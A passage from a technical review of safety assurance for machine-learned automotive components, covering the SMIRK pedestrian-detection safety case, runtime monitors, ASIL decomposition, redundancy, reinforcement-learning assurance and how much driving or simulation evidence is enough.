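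SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear daytime weather, with clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h, and does not sit or lie on the road.

A radar first finds an object and calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. When it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks, and always at full force.

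The team identified two hazards. In the first, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. In the second, "ghost braking", the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. The team judged that this could also be fatal and that the driver could not counteract it. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent ghost braking.

To generate images, the team ran eight simulated human figures through 616 scenarios each and five geometric shapes through 20 each. It then split the data so that no figure or shape appears in more than one set, which avoids the leakage between training and test data that a random split would cause. The team trained the detector on a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a cylinder. The internal test set had 139,526 images of two other adults, a sphere and a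 cone. The verification set had 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

The training data therefore also has no children or road workers. The team compared its figures with Swedish accident statistics and arrived at 12.5 per cent children, 50 per cent men and 37.5 per cent women, but those shares are for the three datasets combined.

### Did the component meet its requirements?

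Engineers from a company that had no part in training the model led the verification. They concluded that the component met every requirement. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
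| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component does not meet the requirement in the last row as written. Borg and colleagues required 99 per cent of sequences to have no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to fail. In the test report, however, they compared the result with a limit of 3 per cent and passed it. The mismatch may be an editing slip.

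The first row also understates the component's performance. Its percentages are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only 96.3 per cent. Of the images that contain a pedestrian, the detector found 99.9 per cent on its own and 98.0 per cent with the anomaly detector.

Without the anomaly detector, the component would have failed the limit on false detections. About half of its 330 false detections within 80 metres were pyramids. Most of the others were children whose predicted box overlapped the true box too little. These count as false detections even though a child is there and braking would be right. This confused newcomers so much that the team recommends internal training on what the scores mean. The anomaly detector rejected every shape and left 23 false detections, mostly of distant children.

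The price was a large rise in missed pedestrians, and nearly all of it fell on one figure. These are the results for each group at all distances:

| Group in the verification data | Images | Missed by detector | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Anyone partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

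Borg and colleagues treat children as the most troublesome group, but 4,035 of the component's 4,329 failures to detect the child happened beyond 80 metres, where a child covers only a few pixels. Closer than that, the component missed the child in 0.6 per cent of images.

The construction worker is the more serious problem. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of him. The three human figures went through the same scenarios, so he should account for about a third of the 87,012 images of people at that range. His miss rate would then be around 9 per cent, above the 7 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues do not discuss this result. Their log of expected errors covers children, people partly outside the picture and the anomaly detector's weakness at close range, but not the construction worker.

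This is probably because his work clothes look unlike anything on the three figures in the training data. If so, the anomaly detector is meeting one of the team's requirements, which is to reject input that does not resemble the training data. The team added another requirement, to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, after a formal inspection in which reviewers read the requirements separately and then compared findings. The two requirements conflict whenever a real person looks unlike those figures, and road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road.

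SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so one wrong rejection before braking starts would leave the driver to avoid hitting the pedestrian, even if the detector identified the person clearly in later images.

### Two collisions that counted as passes

The team then tested the complete system in the simulator. They created 25 scenarios with pedestrians, combining starting positions, distances, figures, speeds and angles so that every pair of values would occur together at least once. Another 13 scenarios had geometric shapes. The team also repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent.

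SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked in all 25 of the original pedestrian scenarios, including the four with the construction worker, but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, it slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit her.

Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK braked in the second case but barely reduced the car's speed, which is hard to accept. If the car had braked at 8 metres per second squared from the start, a normal figure for dry asphalt, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 3.4 metres per second. Either the braking began much later than the results show or the simulated brakes hardly worked, and a reviewer should ask which. Both tests still passed because the criterion required only that SMIRK start to brake.

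The system is meant for speeds up to 70 km/h, but 13 of the 25 tests took place at 6 metres per second (22 km/h) or less, and only five at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) or more. One scenario was planned for 15 to 20 metres per second but appears in the results at 3.73. If the published speeds are right, the tests did not cover all the planned pairs, and they provide the least evidence about the speeds at which a late decision does the most harm.

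### Attacking one branch

The SMIRK argument has dozens of claims. One branch, reduced to its essentials, looks like this:

- **Claim:** Within 50 metres, the component misses pedestrians in no more than 7 per cent of images.
- **Reason:** Independent engineers tested it on images that played no part in its development and that represent its operational design domain.
- **Evidence:** It missed a pedestrian in 2,927 of 92,592 images, or 3.2 per cent.

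A reviewer can test the branch by asking what would have to be false for the claim to fail. The arithmetic is slightly wrong because the total again includes images without people, but the corrected rate of 3.4 per cent is still well under the limit. The test also seems independent, since a separate company led it and the figures were new to the detector.

The weak point is that the images may not be representative. The 3.4 per cent is an average over three figures: two that the component missed less than 1 per cent of the time and a construction worker that it missed about 9 per cent of the time. The average would rise above 7 per cent if roughly three-quarters of pedestrians were as unfamiliar to the anomaly detector as the construction worker. That cannot happen in SMIRK's world, which contains only eight figures, but it might on a real road, where hardly anyone would look like one of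 the three people in the training data.

Even if the claim is true, it supports the claim above it only if 7 per cent is low enough. The team took that limit from earlier research on similar systems, and the companion figure of 93 per cent comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The team reports that feasibility studies and the simulator tests confirmed the 93 per cent figure. Those tests can show that a detector with this accuracy did well in the chosen scenarios, but not whether it would keep collisions to a tolerable number, because the team never set one. The top requirement is that the car brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This allows no errors, so it gives no basis for choosing between 93 and 99 per cent. Hawkins and colleagues want the system's safety requirements to include explicit criteria for acceptable risk, so a reviewer could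 have sent the case back at the first stage.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

A safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe, and its writers then collect support for that claim. Critics object that this invites confirmation bias, since people tend to notice evidence for a conclusion they expect. Drawing partly on a critique by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) says that GSN shows how an argument is structured but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. The paper adds that teams sometimes use GSN to document decisions they have already made.

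Parts of the SMIRK case fit this description. Borg and colleagues say they included one data requirement mainly to match earlier work and to "preempt related questions by safety assessors". A team looking for reasons to reject the component would probably have noticed the construction worker, whose 2,600 misses are in the published results. But the objection is weaker against a public case, because anyone can use the same numbers to argue against its conclusion. Most carmakers' safety cases are confidential, so only an authority or people chosen by the company could find an error like this.

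Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly to address this problem. It keeps the familiar claims, arguments and evidence, and adds "defeaters", which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false. The team must refute each defeater or openly accept it as residual risk. The aim is a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn.

For SMIRK, one defeater could be that the anomaly detector rejects real pedestrians whose clothes were not in the training data. To refute it, the team would need results for each pedestrian figure, not just the average miss rate, and those results would have confirmed the doubt. The team could then have added road workers to the training data, changed the threshold or accepted the risk in writing.

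Assurance 2.0 also sorts the steps of an argument into five types, so that a reviewer knows what to ask about each. One type, "concretion", makes a vague claim specific, as in the step from "identify pedestrians" to "identify 93 per cent of them within 80 metres". That step needs a side claim, a supporting statement that explains why 93 per cent is enough. SMIRK's argument includes a general claim that its requirements are valid, based on the formal inspection, but it does not include a side claim explaining the 93 per cent figure.

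Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve applied the approach to Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single neural network does the whole driving task. They divided the work into three phases (requirements, testing and the period after release), with fifteen steps in total. For each step, they asked whether the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment were adequate, and how this was measured. This gives at least 150 smaller cases, which the team records in spreadsheets.

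The published part is a poor test of whether recording doubts works, because the spreadsheet template has columns for claims, evidence and measurements but none for doubts (called defeaters), and the three worked examples contain none. Much of the evidence is about the process. For example, the team supplies the test planners' CVs and a report confirming that they are qualified. Such records can help identify an incompetent organisation. None of the worked examples includes a result about how the car drives.

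Chen and colleagues say that their three-level breakdown ensures complete coverage. It may well cover every step of a development process, but a team can complete all fifteen steps and still overlook a hazard. An auditor judging by completed steps could have approved SMIRK's verification report, since it has a result for every group. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 still has practical difficulties with confirmation bias and handling defeaters, and that their own qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence.

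The reply to the critics is good in principle but depends on who writes the defeaters. Developers can fill a register with doubts they already know how to answer. A reviewer would learn more from defeaters written by people with no stake in the release, and from how many defeaters led to product changes.

### What changes in a real car

The SMIRK argument includes a claim that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. For SMIRK this is true almost by definition, because the system is only meant to run in the simulator. For a real car, the claim would need separate evidence. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that very similar tests could give considerably different results in two simulators. They expect that the data and deployment stages would change the most for a real car.

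The results on false alarms would carry over least to a real car. The only objects beside SMIRK's road were ones the team put there, so the detector only had to tell people from five geometric shapes. Its data included no signposts, cows or bin bags. The team found that it had to include cylinders in the training data before the detector could tell the shapes from people. The false alarm rate of 0.015 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often a real car would brake unnecessarily.

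The radar results are nearly as limited. All pedestrians had the same simulated radar signature and all shapes had another, simpler one, and the team accepts that more realistic signatures might have changed the outcome. Hawkins and colleagues warn that sensor noise and changes in friction are very hard to simulate, and call for tests with real hardware. SMIRK's detector took a median of 22 milliseconds per image and at most 52, but the computer in a production car could be slower.

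The case also leaves out ordinary engineering failures. In *SMIRK*, the project's online documentation, RISE assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262 and gives no assurance for the outside software tools the team used. RISE forbids any use of SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The published case also doesn't show who would be accountable for it. The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and legal discussions threatened to stall the work, so Borg and colleagues removed most of the details of who had contributed what. That is understandable for a research project, but a carmaker could not do the same at an approval gate, where named people have to accept the evidence.

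## How can conventional software limit what a learned component does in the car?

A team that cannot prove a learned component reliable enough can still limit the harm its errors do. Engineers put ordinary, reviewable code between the component and the brakes or steering, and rest part of the safety case on that code. A runtime monitor is a check of this kind that watches the component while the car drives and limits or overrides it. The main designs differ in what they observe and how soon they must act:

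| Design | What it observes | What it does | When it must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | The car's motion and surroundings | Hands control to a simple backup | While the backup can still recover |
| Command limit | The steering, braking or torque command | Reduces it to a permitted value | Before the command reaches the actuator |
| Redundant sensing | The same scene through another sensor | Brakes or raises an alarm | While there is still room to stop |
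| Out-of-distribution detector | The model's input or internal values | Rejects the output, slows the car or alerts the driver | Before later software uses the output |

### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control between a complex controller, which normally runs, and a simple backup that engineers can verify. The monitor only has to check whether the backup could still recover, not why the complex controller chose a command. In automatic ground-collision avoidance for aircraft, for example, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains.

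*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples with neural networks as the complex controllers. The first network balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor computes a single number from the angles and speeds. The number is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup controller should be able to restore balance. The backup takes over at 1, and the network regains control only when the number falls below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, the two controllers could swap many times a second.

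The monitor also switches if the network's command is late. The control cycle was 4 milliseconds, and the slowest round trip through the network took 3.98 milliseconds, which left almost no margin.

A single bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor should therefore predict the next state, but they left this out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recovery region was cautious. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a vehicle monitor that looks ahead by computing every position the car could reach. It switches to the backup if any of these positions overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

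A real car's recovery region also depends on the road surface. A backup that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h, but 96 metres if a wet road halves the braking. A monitor always set for a dry road may therefore hand over 48 metres too late, while one always set for a wet road will often interrupt a controller that is driving safely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this trade-off for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by computing the region for current conditions and choosing between several backups.

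The backup for a driver-assistance system is often to switch off and leave the driving to the driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out a tacit assumption in ISO 26262 that this is safe. An automated driving system with nobody ready to take over needs a backup that can keep driving, at least until the car has stopped somewhere suitable.

### Limits on commands

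The second example from Nesti and colleagues is a small rover that drives along a corridor. A laser scanner (lidar) measures the distance to obstacles, and conventional code limits the speed in three zones. The limit is 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the code issued a stop command within its 100-millisecond cycle. A car at 100 km/h would travel 2.8 metres in that time.

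The speed caps had no effect in normal use because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The team tested them by doubling the network's commands, as an attacker might, and the rover still finished the course without a collision. As a compromise, the team kept the side zones small, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops.

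The error-detection methods in ISO 26262 already include range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that these generally work as well for learned components as for programmed ones.

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the steering limiter allows a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a wrong steering command takes the car out of its lane in about 0.75 seconds. With a limit of 1 metre per second squared, it takes about 1.3 seconds, which gives the driver more time to react and may justify a better controllability rating. But at 108 km/h, the lower limit also prevents the system from following any bend with a radius under 900 metres, compared with 300 metres for the higher limit.

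Limiting automatic braking involves a similar trade-off. A cap of 4 metres per second squared instead of 8 makes a false alarm less dangerous to the traffic behind, but doubles the braking distance when a pedestrian is really there. No cap helps when the detector misses the pedestrian, because a limiter cannot issue a braking command itself.

### Splitting a safety requirement

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between two elements so that one or both can have a lower ASIL, a method called ASIL decomposition. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. An ASIL D requirement can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM, according to *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, an unofficial summary in the Delegation Risk Framework. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains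 that both elements keep the original rating if they are not independent enough. Part 9 of the standard (ISO, 2018) therefore covers both decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures.

Engineers cannot multiply the ratings as if they were failure rates. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by participants in the standard's development, explains that the method addresses systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures. It adds that some companies apply the method in ways that do not fully match its intent. The two elements are nearly always different designs because two copies of the same program would contain the same mistake, according to the slide deck *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011).

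For a learned component, the most attractive way to split an ASIL D requirement is D plus QM. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a design in which an independent monitor takes on the full original ASIL and the model needs only ordinary quality management (QM). The monitor then has to achieve the safety goal even when the model is wrong.

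How feasible it is to limit a learned component with conventional code depends on the hazard. To avoid unintended braking, conventional code can block a braking request when the radar shows an empty road. To ensure that the car brakes for pedestrians, a monitor would have to find the pedestrians that the model missed, and conventional code for that would again lack a specification. A radar or lidar that reacts to any solid object in the car's path could detect some of them, but the car would also brake for some harmless objects.

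### Failures that coincide

A team might instead use two networks and brake if either one sees a pedestrian. The benefit depends on how often both are wrong about the same scene. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximation for two networks with the same small error rate *p*:

probability that both fail ≈ ρ × *p* + *p*²

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If each network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the errors are unrelated, both miss the same person once in 100 million cases. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to about one in a million. At 0.6, it is one in 17,000, which is hardly better than a single network.

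Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.6 between the errors of two networks that classified handwritten letters, even when the networks had separate training images, different architectures and different starting weights. Each network was wrong on about 10 per cent of the letters. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on 1.1 per cent, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5 per cent. Separate training data reduced the correlation from 0.71, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. These were small networks on simple images, so the figures do not apply to pedestrian detectors. The cause probably does, because a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, like a badly written letter, is hard for any network to classify.

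Programs written by people have the same problem. In a well-known 1986 experiment, independently written missile-detection programs failed together more often than chance would predict. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that combining diverse programs gives an average improvement of one or two orders of magnitude, and suggests that developers make similar mistakes because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

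Morikawa and Matsubara ask for three or more networks that use different kinds of input, or that have different models, training data and development teams. A reviewer should also ask for measurements of how often the networks fail together, since separate teams alone do not prove independence. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between failures is low enough to get the full benefit of redundancy takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

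Different sensors help more than different networks, but they also fail together. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. Their results give these shares:

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both would miss if unrelated | Both missed |
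|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |

Distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect, which explains part of the overall excess, but an excess remains within each distance band. The miss rates cover every labelled object, wherever it was, so they do not measure how often a car would hit something.

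Faults outside the sensors can also defeat redundancy. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of software that freezes or delays the data before the car combines it. The rover's network and monitor share a weakness because both rely on the same lidar for distances. A second system also cannot help if it is switched off, as Uber had done with the factory-fitted emergency braking in its test car during automated driving.

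### What a 99 per cent monitor achieves

Suppose a model makes one dangerous error every 10,000 km and a monitor catches 99 per cent of them. If the monitor's failures are unrelated to the model's, one error gets through every million kilometres. But if a tenth of the errors happen in low sun, where the monitor catches only half, and it still catches 99 per cent of the rest, it misses 5.9 per cent overall. One error then gets through every 170,000 km, about six times as often. The monitor's catch rate therefore has to be measured on the kinds of errors that the model makes.

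False alarms also matter, because the monitor runs all the time and dangerous errors are rare. At an average of 50 km/h, a million kilometres takes 20,000 hours. The model makes 100 dangerous errors in that distance, and the monitor catches 99. If it responds by braking hard, and one needless stop in a hundred leads to a collision from behind, the result is:

| False alarms | Needless stops per million km | Share of stops that were justified | Collisions from behind |
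|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 20,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
| One per 1,000 km | 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| One per 10,000 km | 100 | 50% | 1 |

In the first row, the monitor causes more collisions than it catches errors. A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 7.2 million checks in 10,000 km, and it can be wrong in only one of them to reach the last row. A milder response, such as a warning or gentle slowing, makes more false alarms tolerable but leaves less time to avoid a real collision.

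### The FAME monitor

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in the driving simulator CARLA. Their framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), automatically turns a rule written in signal temporal logic, a precise mathematical language, into a small program. The rule in the experiment required the detector to give any pedestrian within 30 metres in a cone ahead a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. The program used less than 0.1 per cent as much computing time as the detector, and under a megabyte of memory.

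The test ran the YOLOv4 detector on 100 ordinary scenes with clear visibility and 100 hard ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the hard scenes without any sign of trouble, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those, or 93.5 per cent. In one case, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a tracked pedestrian had disappeared. With only 31 failures, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 79 per cent. In the example above, a monitor that catches 93.5 per cent of errors would miss one every 155,000 km.

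The two missed failures show the limits of the design better than the score does. The detector confidently classified a pedestrian as another kind of object, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check this because it contains the true identity of every object, but a car has only its own sensors, so the monitor would need a second source of information to know that the "statue" is a person. It would also need one for a pedestrian the detector never sees, because there is no track to lose.

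Some of the 29 successes might also be unwelcome on the road. In one, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the confidence score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, although the detector never lost the person. The alarm was correct under the rule, but an emergency stop would probably have been unnecessary.

There were no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenes, and Yang and Wang calculate from this, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at most 3.6 per cent per scene. If a scene lasts a minute, a rate of 3.6 per cent would mean about two false alarms an hour, more than in the worst row of the table. The figure also excludes the hard scenes, where false alarms seem most likely.

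The study counted alarms and did not measure whether the car could stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 of the 30 metres to stop, which leaves 1.3 seconds for the monitor to react and the brakes to build pressure. At 70 km/h, only a third of a second is left, or about ten frames at 30 frames a second. A rule that counts good and bad frames over a longer period could raise its alarm too late.

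Yang and Wang suggest that an ASIL B monitor and a verified way of reaching a safe state could support a network in an ASIL D function. The permitted ways of splitting an ASIL D requirement do not seem to allow this. If the requirement is split into two ASIL B parts, the network must meet ASIL B, and if the network counts only as QM, the monitor must meet ASIL D.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

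An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input is from the training data, or how uncertain the model is, and raises an alarm above a threshold, so it does not need a rule for each kind of mistake. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review the methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and divide them into "filters", which are part of the model, and "wrappers", which are separate algorithms around it. Filters need less computation, but their performance depends closely on the model they are supposed to check, so a wrapper is easier to defend as an independent element.

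Hodge and colleagues find that some researchers treat "unfamiliar" as a synonym for "unsafe", and they warn against it. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under a black one, but many detectors would raise an alarm. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected images of a construction worker, which is a more dangerous mistake of the same kind.

The opposite error, a familiar input that the model gets wrong, is harder to find. In the review's example, a traffic-sign detector may have failed to learn a sign that is in its training data, so comparing images with the training set would not raise an alarm. Detectors also do much worse on inputs that closely resemble the training data but mean something different, which the review lists as an open problem.

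An experiment with 20 methods in the review showed that labeling mistakes in the training images also make detection worse. Timing is another weakness. At 30 frames a second, a detector has about 33 milliseconds before the next image arrives, and the safety case must use its slowest time rather than its average. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case. A team that uses one of these methods would usually have to measure these times on the car's own computer.

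### When the controller itself is learned

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. When such a controller manages an engine or battery, conventional code can enforce many safety limits directly, because temperature and voltage are measurable and engineers know the dangerous values. Limits on vehicle motion are harder to enforce because they depend on tyre grip and other road users.

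In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the six stages of AMLAS to reinforcement learning controllers and call the result AMLAS-RL. Because the learner generates its own data by acting, the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and independent verification instead of fixed datasets.

The example is a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses some for entering unsafe zones or hitting an obstacle. These were the results:

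| Requirement | Internal tests (1,000 runs) | Independent tests (500 runs) | Independent tests starting near the obstacle (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| At most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The robot passed the general tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started close to the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the planning stage. The time in unsafe zones is the clearer failure. The other result, 57.6 per cent over 250 runs, could have arisen by chance from a true rate of 60 per cent. Chance variation also makes the 60.2 per cent in the internal tests weak evidence of a pass. Even with an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones, many runs could have exceeded the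 limit of 20.

The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the robot's behaviour and used software to check the requirements against it. The printed formulas swap two labels, so they require the robot to hit the obstacle in at least 60 per cent of runs and reach the goal in at most 10 per cent. The published results fit the intended requirements, so this is probably a writing error, but a reviewer has to check the formulas as carefully as the results.

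Learned controllers can also earn a high reward in unintended ways. Imrie and colleagues suggest that the robot might learn always to drive in reverse, which could be dangerous for its cargo. For problems that appear after integration, they propose a "shield" that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one, like the backup in a Simplex design. The team would have to test that shield close to the obstacle, where it has the least room to intervene.

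## How much testing is enough, and what can simulation count for?

A monitor or shield makes dangerous errors rarer, but some risk always remains. Before testing starts, the team has to decide how much risk is tolerable, because that determines how much evidence it needs.

### Choosing a tolerable risk

Abbaspour and colleagues name four general principles that teams can use to justify an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448:

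- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "globally at least as good": the new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one.
- Positive risk balance (PRB): the system must prevent more harm than it causes.
- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the maker must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM): a technology may add only a little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15. The usual reference rate is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, and the usual limit is a twentieth of that, or 1 per 100,000.

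Suppose a carmaker wants to approve a motorway assistant. Drivers without it have 2.0 deaths per billion kilometres. The assistant prevents 0.8 of these but causes 0.4 of a new kind, for example by braking for nothing, so the total is 1.6. The maker's previous assistant had a rate of 1.5. An extra radar for €20 per car would bring the new one down to 1.3. With these invented figures, the principles disagree:

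| Principle | What it compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | 1.6 deaths with 1.5 for the previous assistant | Fail |
| PRB | 0.8 deaths prevented with 0.4 caused | Pass |
| ALARP | The cost of the radar with the 0.3 deaths it would prevent | Fail until the maker fits the radar |
| MEM | 0.6 added deaths a year per 100,000 drivers with a limit of 1 | Pass |

The ALARP verdict is based on a car lasting 200,000 km. Over that distance, the radar costs about €330,000 per death prevented, while governments commonly value preventing a death at several million euros. If the radar cost €2,000 per car, it would cost €33 million per death prevented, and the maker could reasonably leave it out.

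The MEM figure assumes that each driver covers 15,000 km a year and that all the victims are drivers. It counts only the deaths the assistant causes. Counting all 1.6 would give 2.4 per 100,000, which would fail, but driving without the assistant would also fail, at 3.0. GAMAB has a similar weakness, because the assistant passes if the maker compares it with unassisted drivers. A positive risk balance can hide a shift in who gets hurt, for instance if the assistant protects its own driver but endangers people in the car behind. A reviewer should therefore want the principle and the point of comparison in writing before any results come in.

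### The zero-failure rule

The simplest evidence for a low rate is a long distance without an event. If events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

Demonstrating Qualcomm's example target of one undesired event per million kilometres therefore takes about 3 million event-free kilometres. If one event occurs, the required distance rises to 4.7 million kilometres, and if two occur, it rises to 6.3 million.

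The rule is hard on systems that only just meet the target:

| True rate | Chance of 3 million km without an event |
|---|---|
| One per million km | 5% |
| One per 2 million km | 22% |
| One per 10 million km | 74% |
| One per 100 million km | 97% |

A team that wants a good chance of passing needs a system at least ten times better than the target, or a much longer test.

### RAND's calculation

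Deaths are far rarer than one per million kilometres. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. This would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

The zero-failure rule explains the lower figure. At about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate then, it requires 270 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Estimating the actual rate to within 20 per cent would take even longer. It requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, that means almost 9 billion miles.

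Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Bishop (2016) disagreed in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He read from RAND's own graph that a million miles could show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars crash no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from being fatal.

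Bishop seems right that 10 million miles would reveal a lot about crashes. But his argument about deaths works less well for pedestrians, who have neither seat belts nor airbags. A system that avoids many parking bumps but occasionally hits a stationary lorry at full speed could also lower the crash rate while raising the death rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the test cars would have to encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A company that tests mostly in dry weather on familiar streets can't meet that requirement, however far it drives.

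### Old kilometres, new software

The kilometres driven are also evidence for only one version of the software. A hundred cars each covering 500 km a day need 60 days to drive 3 million km. If the team retrains the detector every two months, it will finish collecting evidence for each version just as it replaces that version.

Adding up the test kilometres of successive versions assumes that no version is worse than the one before. Suppose retraining improves the detector on average but makes it miss a certain type of trailer, which leads to one dangerous event every 500,000 km. The kilometres driven with earlier versions provide no information about this fault. After 300,000 km, the new version would still have a 55 per cent chance of having had no such event.

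Engineers can sometimes show that a change to hand-written code has no effect on braking. They can rarely show this after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change every number in the network, so the team has to test the behaviour again. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that road testing exposes the public to the failures it is meant to find. Teams therefore repeat most of their tests on recordings, on test benches and in simulators.

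### From kilometres to scenarios

A scenario describes the road, the conditions, the other road users and how they behave over time. In a cut-in scenario, for example, another car moves into the lane ahead, and engineers vary its speed, distance and sideways movement. They can stage this in a simulator or on a track instead of waiting for it to happen.

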